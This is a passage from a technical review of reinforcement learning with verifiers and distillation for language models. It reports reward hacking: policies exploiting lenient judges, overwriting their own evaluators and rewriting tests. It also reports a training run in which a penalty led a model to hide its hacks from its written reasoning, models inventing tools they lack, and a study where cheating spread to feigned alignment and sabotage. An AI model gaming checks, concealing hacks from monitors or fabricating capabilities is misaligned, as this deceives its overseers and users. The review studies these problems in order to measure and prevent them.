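When a judging model accepts empty or meaningless answers, developers can collect such answers, label them as wrong and fine-tune the judge on them. Li, Wu and Liu did this after five of their ten training runs on MATH had collapsed, using short strings they found by searching the judge's own likely outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had inflated the average. Across two datasets, this fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives.

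A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A deliberate search is a harsher test than training, and this policy did not find the remaining triggers in ten attempts. A different or stronger policy might find them. The experiment covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on responses that were cut off before reaching an answer and labelled incorrect. The judge's false-positive rate on their known triggers fell to 0.1%, but they tested it only on fixed answers. Adding more judges is not an easy substitute, because in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

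### Using a perfect verifier for some of the steps

An accurate check that is too slow or expensive to run at every training step may still be practical at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic task by alternating between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. In the runs that had plateaued, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to recover most of the lost performance, though training took longer. In the run that had collapsed, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required using the perfect verifier every second step.

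In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Training worked anyway because the policy came to produce the trigger and correct arithmetic together. Once every rollout contains the trigger, only the steps that use the perfect verifier still train the policy. A 500-step run therefore has 50 useful steps on the sparser schedule and 250 on the denser one.

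A harmful trigger leaves less time for this to happen. Nine consecutive steps that favour bad answers can make correct ones so rare that a group contains none, and the perfect verifier then gives every rollout a reward of zero. This is probably why preventing collapse required much more frequent checking.

The cost of using a perfect verifier depends on the task. A program can check arithmetic for almost nothing, but if the verifier is an expert or an expensive model, using it on half of the steps saves at most half the cost of using it on all of them. Auditing accepted answers, as Moya and colleagues did in their copying task, may need fewer checks, but the audit has to cover every kind of error the policy makes.

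The lingering trigger can also matter after training. Although a stray "Certainly" is harmless, a habit of tampering with a grader would be harmful even in a policy that also solves the task.

### Detecting shortcuts and penalising them

Developers can also look for signs that a rollout took a shortcut, instead of correcting the verdict. These signs are hard to find from the output alone. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a language model checked coding agents' work for synthetic hacks. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 (where 1 is perfect) when it could compare ten attempts at once, but its score for hacks that depended on the meaning of the code stayed between 0.0 and 0.4.

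Wu and Tang used pairs of contrasting sentences to extract a direction associated with taking shortcuts from the policy's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found that this direction tracked hacking during training, then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that could overwrite its own evaluator, from 99.9% to 24.9%, and raised the share of programming problems it actually solved from 1.2% to 12.0%.

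Changing what the policy learned still left hacking in a quarter of the rollouts, but it worked much better than suppressing the same direction only during text generation, which left the hacking rate at 72.3%. The training-time method needs access to the model's internals, and Wu and Tang tested it on a single exploit.

Any penalty based on a detector also rewards a policy for avoiding detection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026).

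*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would look like success to anyone reading only the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the decline in open hacking.

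In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, but does not show that it caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

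Penalising an internal signal could have the same effect, by favouring shortcuts that the signal misses. The best evidence that this did not fully happen in Wu and Tang's experiment is that the policy solved more problems, which it could not have done merely by hiding its hacks.

### What to measure during training

A developer cannot judge any of these repairs by the verifier reward, because a successful hack also raises it. Gupta and Joshi recommend plotting an oracle reward beside the verifier reward and reporting both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Grading a small sample with the oracle is enough to estimate all of these quantities, provided the sample includes both accepted and rejected answers.

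Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 rollouts. An expert checks 100 of the accepted answers and finds 20 wrong, then checks 100 of the rejected answers and finds 10 correct. Scaling up these rates gives an estimated 120 wrong answers among the 600 accepted and 40 correct answers among the 400 rejected.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Rejected | 40 | 360 | 400 |
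| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The verifier reward is 0.60 and the oracle reward is 0.52. The verifier accepts 120 of the 480 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 25%, and these make up 20% of the answers it accepts. It rejects 40 of the 520 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 8%. These two rates give a J of about 0.67.

The gap between the two rewards is not enough by itself, because it would be zero if the verifier wrongly accepted 120 answers and wrongly rejected another 120. The error rates also need uncertainty ranges. Even if a sample of 100 accepted answers contains no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among accepted answers could be as high as about 3%, and training can make a rare error common.

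Audits at the start and end can also miss when a problem begins. The run by Huang and colleagues went wrong only after about 450 steps, while the collapses that Li, Wu and Liu observed locked in within about 170 steps. Checking at regular intervals, and keeping the best checkpoint as well as the last, gives developers a chance to stop a run before the model loses what it has learned. Gupta and Joshi also recommend repeating runs with different seeds, reporting pass@k alongside pass@1, and testing judging models with adversarial answers.

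The audit is most informative if its verdicts are not used in the reward. The policy can learn to exploit any check that helps set the reward, and the developer then needs another independent check to find out whether it has.

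## What verifier training does to open-ended and unverified tasks

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake scores only part of what people want. A test suite checks whether a program works but not whether a colleague can understand it, and a letter or advice has no correct answer to check against. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT use in which such open-ended requests made up 56.4% of the total.

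People often say that RLVR degrades a model on these tasks, but they can mean different things. The model may get better at mathematics but no better at conversation. It may get worse at something it used to do well. Or its outputs may become more alike in style while its average score stays the same or rises.

Several mechanisms can produce these results. If every program that passes the tests earns the same reward, readability can drift without affecting the reward. Because tasks share parameters, an update on an algebra problem can also change how the model writes a letter. When a checker gives zero both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know", the model loses no reward by guessing.

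### Separating the prompts from the reward

Mathematics training and chat training usually differ in both their prompts and the source of the reward, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with reference answers from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended chat requests.

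The reward came from either a verifier, which checked the final answer, or a reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scored the whole response without a reference answer. Two benchmarks measured open-ended quality by having a judging model compare the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, also corrects for response length. All scores are percentages.

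| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
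| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics, worked about as well on MATH-500 as training on competition problems. Open-ended quality varied far more. With mathematics prompts and a verifier, the AlpacaEval score reached 27.2 after five passes through the data and only 29.9 after fifteen. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions scored 30.3. Verifier training therefore plateaued well above the starting score and well below the score reached with the reward model.

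Yin, Fu and colleagues conclude that open-ended quality stays low when training uses a verifier, regardless of the prompts. They could test this only on prompts with reference answers, because a verifier can't check open-ended chat. A reward model wasn't enough by itself. With mathematics prompts, it added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and scored slightly below a verifier used with many-subject prompts. With the many-subject prompts, it added 12.7 points. The gain was smaller on mathematics probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that a preference model can reward.

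Much of the rise from 4.3 may also come from the model learning to finish its answers, rather than from better conversation. The base model ran into the length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after verifier training on mathematics. The same experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a cleaner test because that model could already chat. Verifier training barely changed its open-ended scores, moving AlpacaEval from 20.8 to about 23 and leaving Arena-Hard within about a point of its original 26.0. Training with the reward model on chat prompts raised the two scores to 35.1 and 45.9, respectively.

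The size of the gap depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained Qwen model led the two verifier-trained ones by 26 to 31 points under the main judge and by 10.5 to 13 points under Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reward model trained on preferences also has a natural advantage on a benchmark that measures preferences. Still, the order was the same under both judges, and it held after a separate correction for length and formatting on Arena-Hard.

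In one experiment, however, Yin, Fu and colleagues continued training the chat-trained model with a verifier on mathematics, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Its Arena-Hard score did not fall. When they continued with many subjects instead of mathematics, neither score fell by a full point. The loss seems to come from narrow prompts late in training, though they ran each training sequence only once.

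### Rewritten programs and ominous stories

*Right in the Right Way* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty Python programs from coding contests, with unit tests as the reward. The model learned to rewrite everything from scratch, even though the prompt instructed it to correct the existing code instead.

People had fixed the same kinds of programs with small edits. The tests gave a full rewrite and a small edit the same reward, and a rewrite may be easier for a policy that can write a standard solution but has trouble finding someone else's mistake. This hardly matters in a contest program, but in a large codebase somebody has to review every changed line.

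*Right in the Right Way* also trained Llama-3.1-8B to write short stories, using a reward from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with one written by a person. The result is therefore evidence about automatic rewards in general, not about checks that a program can carry out. A different judge, GPT-5.5, also preferred the model's stories more often after training. But more than half of the trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other training methods.

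The loss of variety appears only across many stories, much as in mathematical reasoning it appears only across many attempts at a problem. A reader who saw one story might well think that the model had improved. A win rate does not measure this loss because the judge compares only two stories at a time.

### When mathematics training helps or hurts other tasks

The best evidence that RLVR preserves other abilities comes from a comparison with imitation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways, using either GRPO that rewarded correct answers or supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

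On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the base model scored 69.2%. It scored 70.0% after reinforcement learning and about 42% after fine-tuning. Across four benchmarks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%, while two versions of fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1% and 29.0%.

A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already writes, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's text. Huan and colleagues found that the model's token probabilities changed less after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Their measurements of its internal activations are less convincing. On tasks that need little reasoning, average activations shifted by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and by 38.2 after one version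 of fine-tuning, a gap that seems too small to explain such different scores.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from that study. The table gives scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
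|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Fine-tuning again did more damage than reinforcement learning on most tasks, and cut IFEval scores to 22.0% for Qwen and 23.9% for Gemma. Some fine-tuned scores were exactly zero, which suggests unreadable or unfinished answers more than lost knowledge. Reinforcement learning also did some harm, but this differed between models. Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better.

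Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on mathematics favours strategies that work on many of the training problems. In their idealised model, it eventually removes the other strategies but preserves the relative odds of those that remain. If S is the set of favoured strategies and M the set that works on a new task, the probability of choosing a working strategy after training is

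P(S ∩ M) / P(S)

where P gives the probabilities before training.

Suppose a model handles scheduling requests by listing the options 50% of the time, working backwards 30% of the time, and asking for missing information 20% of the time. Mathematics training favours the first two approaches, so their probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the model stops asking for missing information. Its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% on a request where only listing the options works, but falls from 20% to zero on a request that can't be answered without more information.

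On this account, RLVR preserves or improves another ability when the strategies it favours also work there, and harms it when the task needs a strategy that RLVR suppresses. The effect also depends on the model's tendencies before training, so the same data can help Qwen and hurt Gemma. A comparison of solutions fits this account: Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before training and 2.66 after. However, the theory assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed. Nobody can list the model's strategies in advance either, so the theory is better at explaining opposite results than at predicting them.

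The two studies also have an unresolved conflict over IFEval. Scores rose by 0.8 points in the study by Huan and colleagues and fell by 6.6 in the later one, although both used the same base model and the same source of problems. Too much mathematics training is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model that kept its score had improved far more at mathematics. The evaluations clearly differed, since the two studies scored the same model before training at 10.7% and 54.3% on ACPBench, a planning benchmark. When baselines differ this much between studies, a change of a few points in one study is weak evidence of either transfer or forgetting.

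### Training on instructions that a program can check

IFEval tests models on checkable rules, and recipes such as *Tulu 3* train models on similar rules. A model can get better at the constraints in its training set without getting better at following instructions in general.

IFBench, a benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, tests models on 58 constraints chosen to differ from the familiar ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to overfit to a small set of constraints and struggle with new ones. The same work found that RLVR can also improve performance on new constraints. The overfitting therefore seems to come from a narrow set of rules and to be avoidable even when a program checks the instructions. A model that obeys every constraint may still write a poor reply, since a word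 count, for example, doesn't measure whether the words are useful.

### When the right response is not to answer

A correctness check discourages a model from admitting ignorance. Suppose a model guesses at an obscure fact in eight of sixteen rollouts, with one guess right, and says it doesn't know in the other eight. Only the correct guess earns a reward. Under GRPO its advantage is +3.87, and every other rollout gets −0.26. The average advantage is +0.26 for the guesses and −0.26 for the admissions, so the update favours guessing even though seven of the eight guesses were wrong.

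A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1, admitting ignorance earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c, guessing raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%.

Tu and colleagues measured abstention on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions that the compared models had attempted was about 17% for both, so the trained model was answering far more often without knowing more. (The count includes any response from which no answer could be extracted, so tidier formatting may explain some of the drop.)

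This effect also appeared without a verifier. A version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions left only 76 questions unanswered. Learning from long, confident worked solutions may discourage abstention even without a reward.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changed less consistently. Tu and colleagues measured the average gap between the two, so lower is better. After reinforcement learning, the gap grew from 0.591 to 0.600 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 0.598 to 0.684 for a 14-billion-parameter model. But DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap than DeepSeek-V3, 0.317 compared with 0.496, and was also more accurate. R1 left far fewer questions unanswered, so a model can abstain less and still be better calibrated on the questions it answers.

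### Invented tools

Models that use tools have a similar problem when the right tool is missing. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that required a particular tool, such as a live lookup, and gave the model no tools. The correct response is to say that the tool is unavailable. A judging model counted how often the model responded as if it had the tool.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, requiring it to reason before each action. Its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, while instruction following fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval. But when given no tools, the trained model invented one 90.2% of the time, up from 34.8% before training. When given one irrelevant tool, it misused that tool or invented another every time, up from 54.7%. A developer who checked only the usual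 benchmarks would have missed these increases.

Yin, Sha and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to reasoning. When they repeated the training without the reasoning step, invented tool use reached only 41.4%. But the model trained without reasoning also learned much less, with a final task reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45, so the difference could reflect how far training had progressed.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning plays some role. GRPO on grade-school mathematics, which involved no tools, also increased invented tool use. A version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions invented tools 74.3% of the time. However, turning on Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, so a model can reason at length and still usually respond that a tool is missing.

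The behaviour was hard to repair afterwards. An explicit instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, still well above its original level, and cut the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers call the trade-off unavoidable, but two attempted repairs are too few to support that conclusion. They did not try including tasks with missing tools in the reinforcement learning itself, where an honest refusal could have earned the reward.

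### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a verifier can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although training had rewarded none of these.

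Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where chat tests alone would have missed it. Training with prompts that presented cheating as acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend partly on how the training context presents it.

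The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training environments, but not how often it happens, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where the exploits would work. Khalifa and colleagues saw a milder version in small models, whose cheating spread from number puzzles to another coding task.

### Rewarding what the verifier leaves out

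The most direct remedy is to add open-ended prompts with a reward suited to them. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained on an equal mix of mathematics, scored by a verifier, and chat, scored by a reward model. The resulting model scored 81.0% on MATH-500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval. Using the reward model for both halves gave 78.6% and 54.0%, so the verifier improved mathematics slightly but made chat performance worse.

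In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no such decline with Qwen2.5-3B. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the model's average from 46.1 to 51.9 on mathematics and from 9.6 to 22.6 on open-ended tasks. Replacing half of the problems with open-ended prompts kept the mathematics average at 51.9 and raised the open-ended average to 30.7.

Their open-ended reward is a program. For each prompt, a language model first extracts keywords from a good reference response and writes simple checks of style, such as length and formatting. During training, the program finds the keywords in the policy's response and computes

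length of the longest matching sequence / number of keywords in the longer list

where the two lists are the keywords found in the reference and in the response, in order and with repetitions. Suppose the reference contains three keywords and the policy writes the same three in order, three times over. The longest match has length 3 and the policy's list has length 9, so the score is 0.33.

A simpler version that only counted keywords would have given full marks. When Jiang and colleagues tried it, the policy wrote bloated responses to include more keywords, and the open-ended average was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the better formula. That formula blocks this exploit, but it still measures resemblance to a reference and would undervalue a good response that took a different approach.

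### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, almost entirely avoid scoring open-ended writing. They show the policy a request with two responses, one of which an existing dataset labels as better, and reward it for choosing that one. A program can check without error whether the choice matches the label, but the label is only somebody's preference, and a random guess is right half the time.

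Choosing between A and B also never requires the policy to write a full reply. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained on these questions alone, response length collapsed. They also had to train with a reward model on a small set of ordinary prompts, so the method reduces the need for one but doesn't eliminate it.

With that addition, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 after training with the reward model alone. Almost half of the lead came from AlpacaEval. The lead was 1.75 points when both methods used the same prompts, and 0.50 on a model without built-in reasoning. Learning to judge responses may help a reasoning model write them, but the benefit looks modest and depends on the model.

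Training can lower scores even without a verifier. In one comparison run, training the reasoning model with only a reward model, on prompts taken from the multiple-choice questions, lowered its IFEval score from 72.6% to 67.3%.

### Learning from human examples

Examples of good work can convey qualities that nobody has written down as a rule. The VARL method in *Right in the Right Way* trains a discriminator network to distinguish human outputs from the policy's. The reward is the verifier's score multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is human, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks.

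A discriminator trained to tell human outputs from the policy's penalises any feature that the policy overuses. If a feature occurs in a share h of human outputs and a share m of the policy's, an ideal discriminator that sees only this feature gives an output containing it a probability h/(h + m) of being human. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, an ominous story gets 0.17 and any other story 0.64. When the shares match, both get 0.5 and the penalty disappears.

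In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about what training on the tests alone achieved, and its edits were close in size to human ones. Its stories won slightly fewer comparisons than those from a model trained on the judge alone, but they were more varied. A stronger KL penalty preserved less of the human style and reduced quality more.

VARL also reduced cheating on Countdown-Code, the puzzle in which a model can rewrite its own test. Its hacking rate was 1%, compared with more than 96% for ordinary RLVR at every KL setting tried. The examples for this task came from o4-mini, and 10% of them contained hacks. A model that matched the examples perfectly would have reproduced those hacks too, so the theory alone does not explain the 1% rate. A different run or a larger share of bad examples might give a different result.

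When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's responses swung between long and short. So the researchers had to give it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Someone must therefore still decide which qualities matter and have thousands of examples that show them.

### Judging against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as believable characters or a clear explanation of medical risks, that a judging model uses to score a response. It is cheaper than human feedback and more specific than a general preference score, but it stays the same as the model trains. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction against a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not improve consistently during training.

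They interpret this as reward hacking. It could also be partly because the reward provides no signal once nearly every story gets full marks. Either way, training led to a plateau, not the kind of collapse caused by judges that accept empty answers. On one fiction benchmark, the model trained with the fixed rubric still beat the original 57.5% of the time.

Their alternative changes the reward criteria during training. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of the policy's own stories on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so the stories cannot all earn the maximum reward at once. Every 100 steps, a new criterion is added with half of the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally.

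The model trained with this method had a 73.9% win rate on the fiction benchmark and kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which matters more than the automatic scores because the training used no human judgments. The comparison with the fixed rubric changes both the form of judging and the schedule of criteria, so it does not separate their effects. The method also does not account for qualities missing from the list of criteria, and a story that wins on every listed criterion can still resemble all the others.

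## Why a stronger teacher can teach a student less

A teacher with higher benchmark scores sometimes improves a student less than a weaker teacher does, and in some experiments it has made the student worse. Wang and colleagues note that this is a recurring problem in distillation. There is an additional reason for it in on-policy distillation (OPD), where the teacher scores the student's own rollouts. OPD depends on the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's text, which can be a poor guide even when the teacher's own answers, which benchmarks measure, are excellent.

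### Copying the teacher's text

In off-policy distillation, the teacher never has to judge the student's text, but exposure bias remains, because a small early error can lead the student into situations the teacher's text never covered. Suppose a student has a one in a thousand chance of making its first error at each step, and every later step is also wrong because nothing in training showed it how to recover. Over 100 steps, it will get about 4.9 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered from each error at once. In this worst case, the average number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has both more chances for a first error and more steps after it.

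Zhang traces the on-policy remedy to earlier work on imitation learning, in which a learner acts on its own and an expert then gives feedback on the situations the learner reached. OPD applies the same approach to text.

In practice, exposure bias may do less harm than this argument suggests. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained several specialists from one base model, then tried to combine their abilities in a fresh copy of it. With Qwen3-8B, imitation recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains on a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and OPD recovered 97.9%. On three tasks that require acting in an environment, imitation recovered 99.0% and OPD 99.3%. OPD used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours for training in the first case and 23.1 times as many in the second, not counting the one-off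 compute needed to generate the teachers' solutions.

They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and had the student imitate only successful solutions. The best rates for off-policy training were about five times those for OPD, so a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. They also re-ran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy training, from the Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD papers. The table gives OPD's lead over imitation in percentage points.

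| Comparison | Published lead | Lead after retuning both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

For all but SKD, Xie and colleagues tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which may inflate both methods' scores. But tuning doesn't explain most of the change for TCOD, because their first attempt at its imitation baseline scored 65.7% before any tuning, compared with the 28.8% reported in the original paper.

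When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from 8-billion-parameter specialists instead of specialists its own size, the share of the teachers' gains that OPD recovered fell from 96.9% to 77.4% on the mixed tasks and from 96.8% to 73.3% on the agent tasks. The larger teachers had more to pass on, so a smaller share need not mean a worse student. Imitation still recovered 92.5% and 99.3% with the larger teachers, but it lowered the student's scores on benchmarks outside the specialists' training by 9.2 and 14.8 points, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 for OPD.

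### Four teachers for one student

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains the student on the situations its own outputs create, but the teacher must then score text it would not have generated, including the student's mistakes and odd phrasing.

Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The teachers were the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and versions of both that were trained further with GRPO. The 4B-GRPO teacher was the strongest, scoring 57.1% on AIME 2025, but its student stayed near 2% throughout training. The best student came from the 1.7B-GRPO teacher, which scored only 32.5%.

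The same paper's table of final scores shows a milder result. The student of the 4B-GRPO teacher scored 9.4% on AIME 2025, or 13.5% when training capped extreme log-ratios, and the paper does not explain the difference from 2%. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, that student averaged 26.7% without the cap, while the student of the 1.7B-GRPO teacher averaged 28.1%. Both did better than the same model trained with GRPO alone, which averaged 22.4%, so the student did learn something from the stronger teacher. But although that teacher averaged 15 points higher than the weaker one, its student was no better, and probably slightly worse.

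The student no longer did worse with the stronger teacher when it was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, which was closer to its teachers than the earlier student. It averaged 34.4% over four competitions with the 4B-GRPO teacher and 33.4% with the 1.7B-GRPO teacher. Wang and colleagues call this lead decisive, but it comes almost entirely from AIME 2025, and the student scored higher with the weaker teacher on one of the four competitions.

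### When correct rollouts get the lower score

To explain the failure, Wang and colleagues define the informativeness of a teacher's signal as

I = (average of ℓ̄ over correct rollouts) − (average of ℓ̄ over incorrect rollouts)

where ℓ̄ is the mean log-ratio of the tokens in a rollout. A positive value means that the teacher favours the student's correct rollouts over its wrong ones.

The value can be negative even when the teacher solves every problem. Suppose a student writes two 30-token rollouts for the ribbon problem. One subtracts correctly but in a cramped notation that the teacher would hardly ever use, so its mean log-ratio is −0.50. The other adds the lengths in fluent sentences. The log-ratio of −3.00 at the "+" contributes only −0.10 to its mean, because the other 29 tokens share the average, and those tokens look ordinary to the teacher. If that rollout's mean is −0.20, then

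I = −0.50 − (−0.20) = −0.30

and the update penalises the correct rollout more heavily per token than the wrong one.

In the four-teacher experiment, informativeness stayed below zero for the 4B-GRPO teacher. It stayed close to zero for the two ordinary post-trained teachers, whose students improved quickly on MATH-500 and then stalled on AIME 2025. Informativeness for the 1.7B-GRPO teacher started negative and later rose above zero, and its student improved rapidly late in training and overtook the others.

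Wang and colleagues say that informativeness precisely predicts these outcomes, but there are only four runs. The measure also depends on the student's rollouts, which change during training, so a rise in informativeness may partly result from learning. The two teachers with informativeness near zero show that a student can gain a lot from a signal that hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, perhaps by picking up how the teacher sets out a solution.

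A teacher's higher scores don't guarantee that the student will improve. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. One was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the other was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family with slightly higher scores. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher with JustRL, but did not improve at all with the 7B model.

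Yet the 7B teacher ranked rollouts as well as JustRL did. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect rollout, it gave the correct one the higher mean log-ratio 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. The 7B teacher's per-token signals became larger than JustRL's, but the gradients stayed smaller. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that this is because its signals pointed in conflicting directions at different tokens and partly cancelled out, though they did not test this directly.

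### Tokens the student almost never writes

Another explanation starts from a single token. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, worked out how one OPD update changes a student's probabilities at one position, treating the scores behind those probabilities as free parameters. If the student samples a token to which it gives probability p, and the token's log-ratio is ℓ, that probability changes by about

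ηℓp [(1 − p)² + Σ q²]

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the probabilities q of all the other tokens. The factor p matters most here. However large the log-ratio, a token with a tiny probability gets a tiny change.

Suppose a position has only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The student samples that token about once in a thousand visits. When it does, the log-ratio of teacher to student probability is +6.80, but the update raises the token's probability by only 0.014η, where η is the learning rate. On the other visits, the student samples the second token, with a log-ratio of −2.30, and lowering that token's probability barely raises the first's. The first token gains an average of about 0.000018η per visit. If the student had started at 0.4, the average gain would be 0.30η, more than 16,000 times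 as much.

Another problem with a real vocabulary is that a negative log-ratio lowers the probability of the student's preferred token without specifying which token should replace it. In a simulation by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, repeated updates eliminated the student's preferred token, but its probability went to other tokens while the teacher's preferred token stayed near zero. Computing the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary would remove the sampling randomness but not the problem, because the average update still scales with the student's probability for each token.

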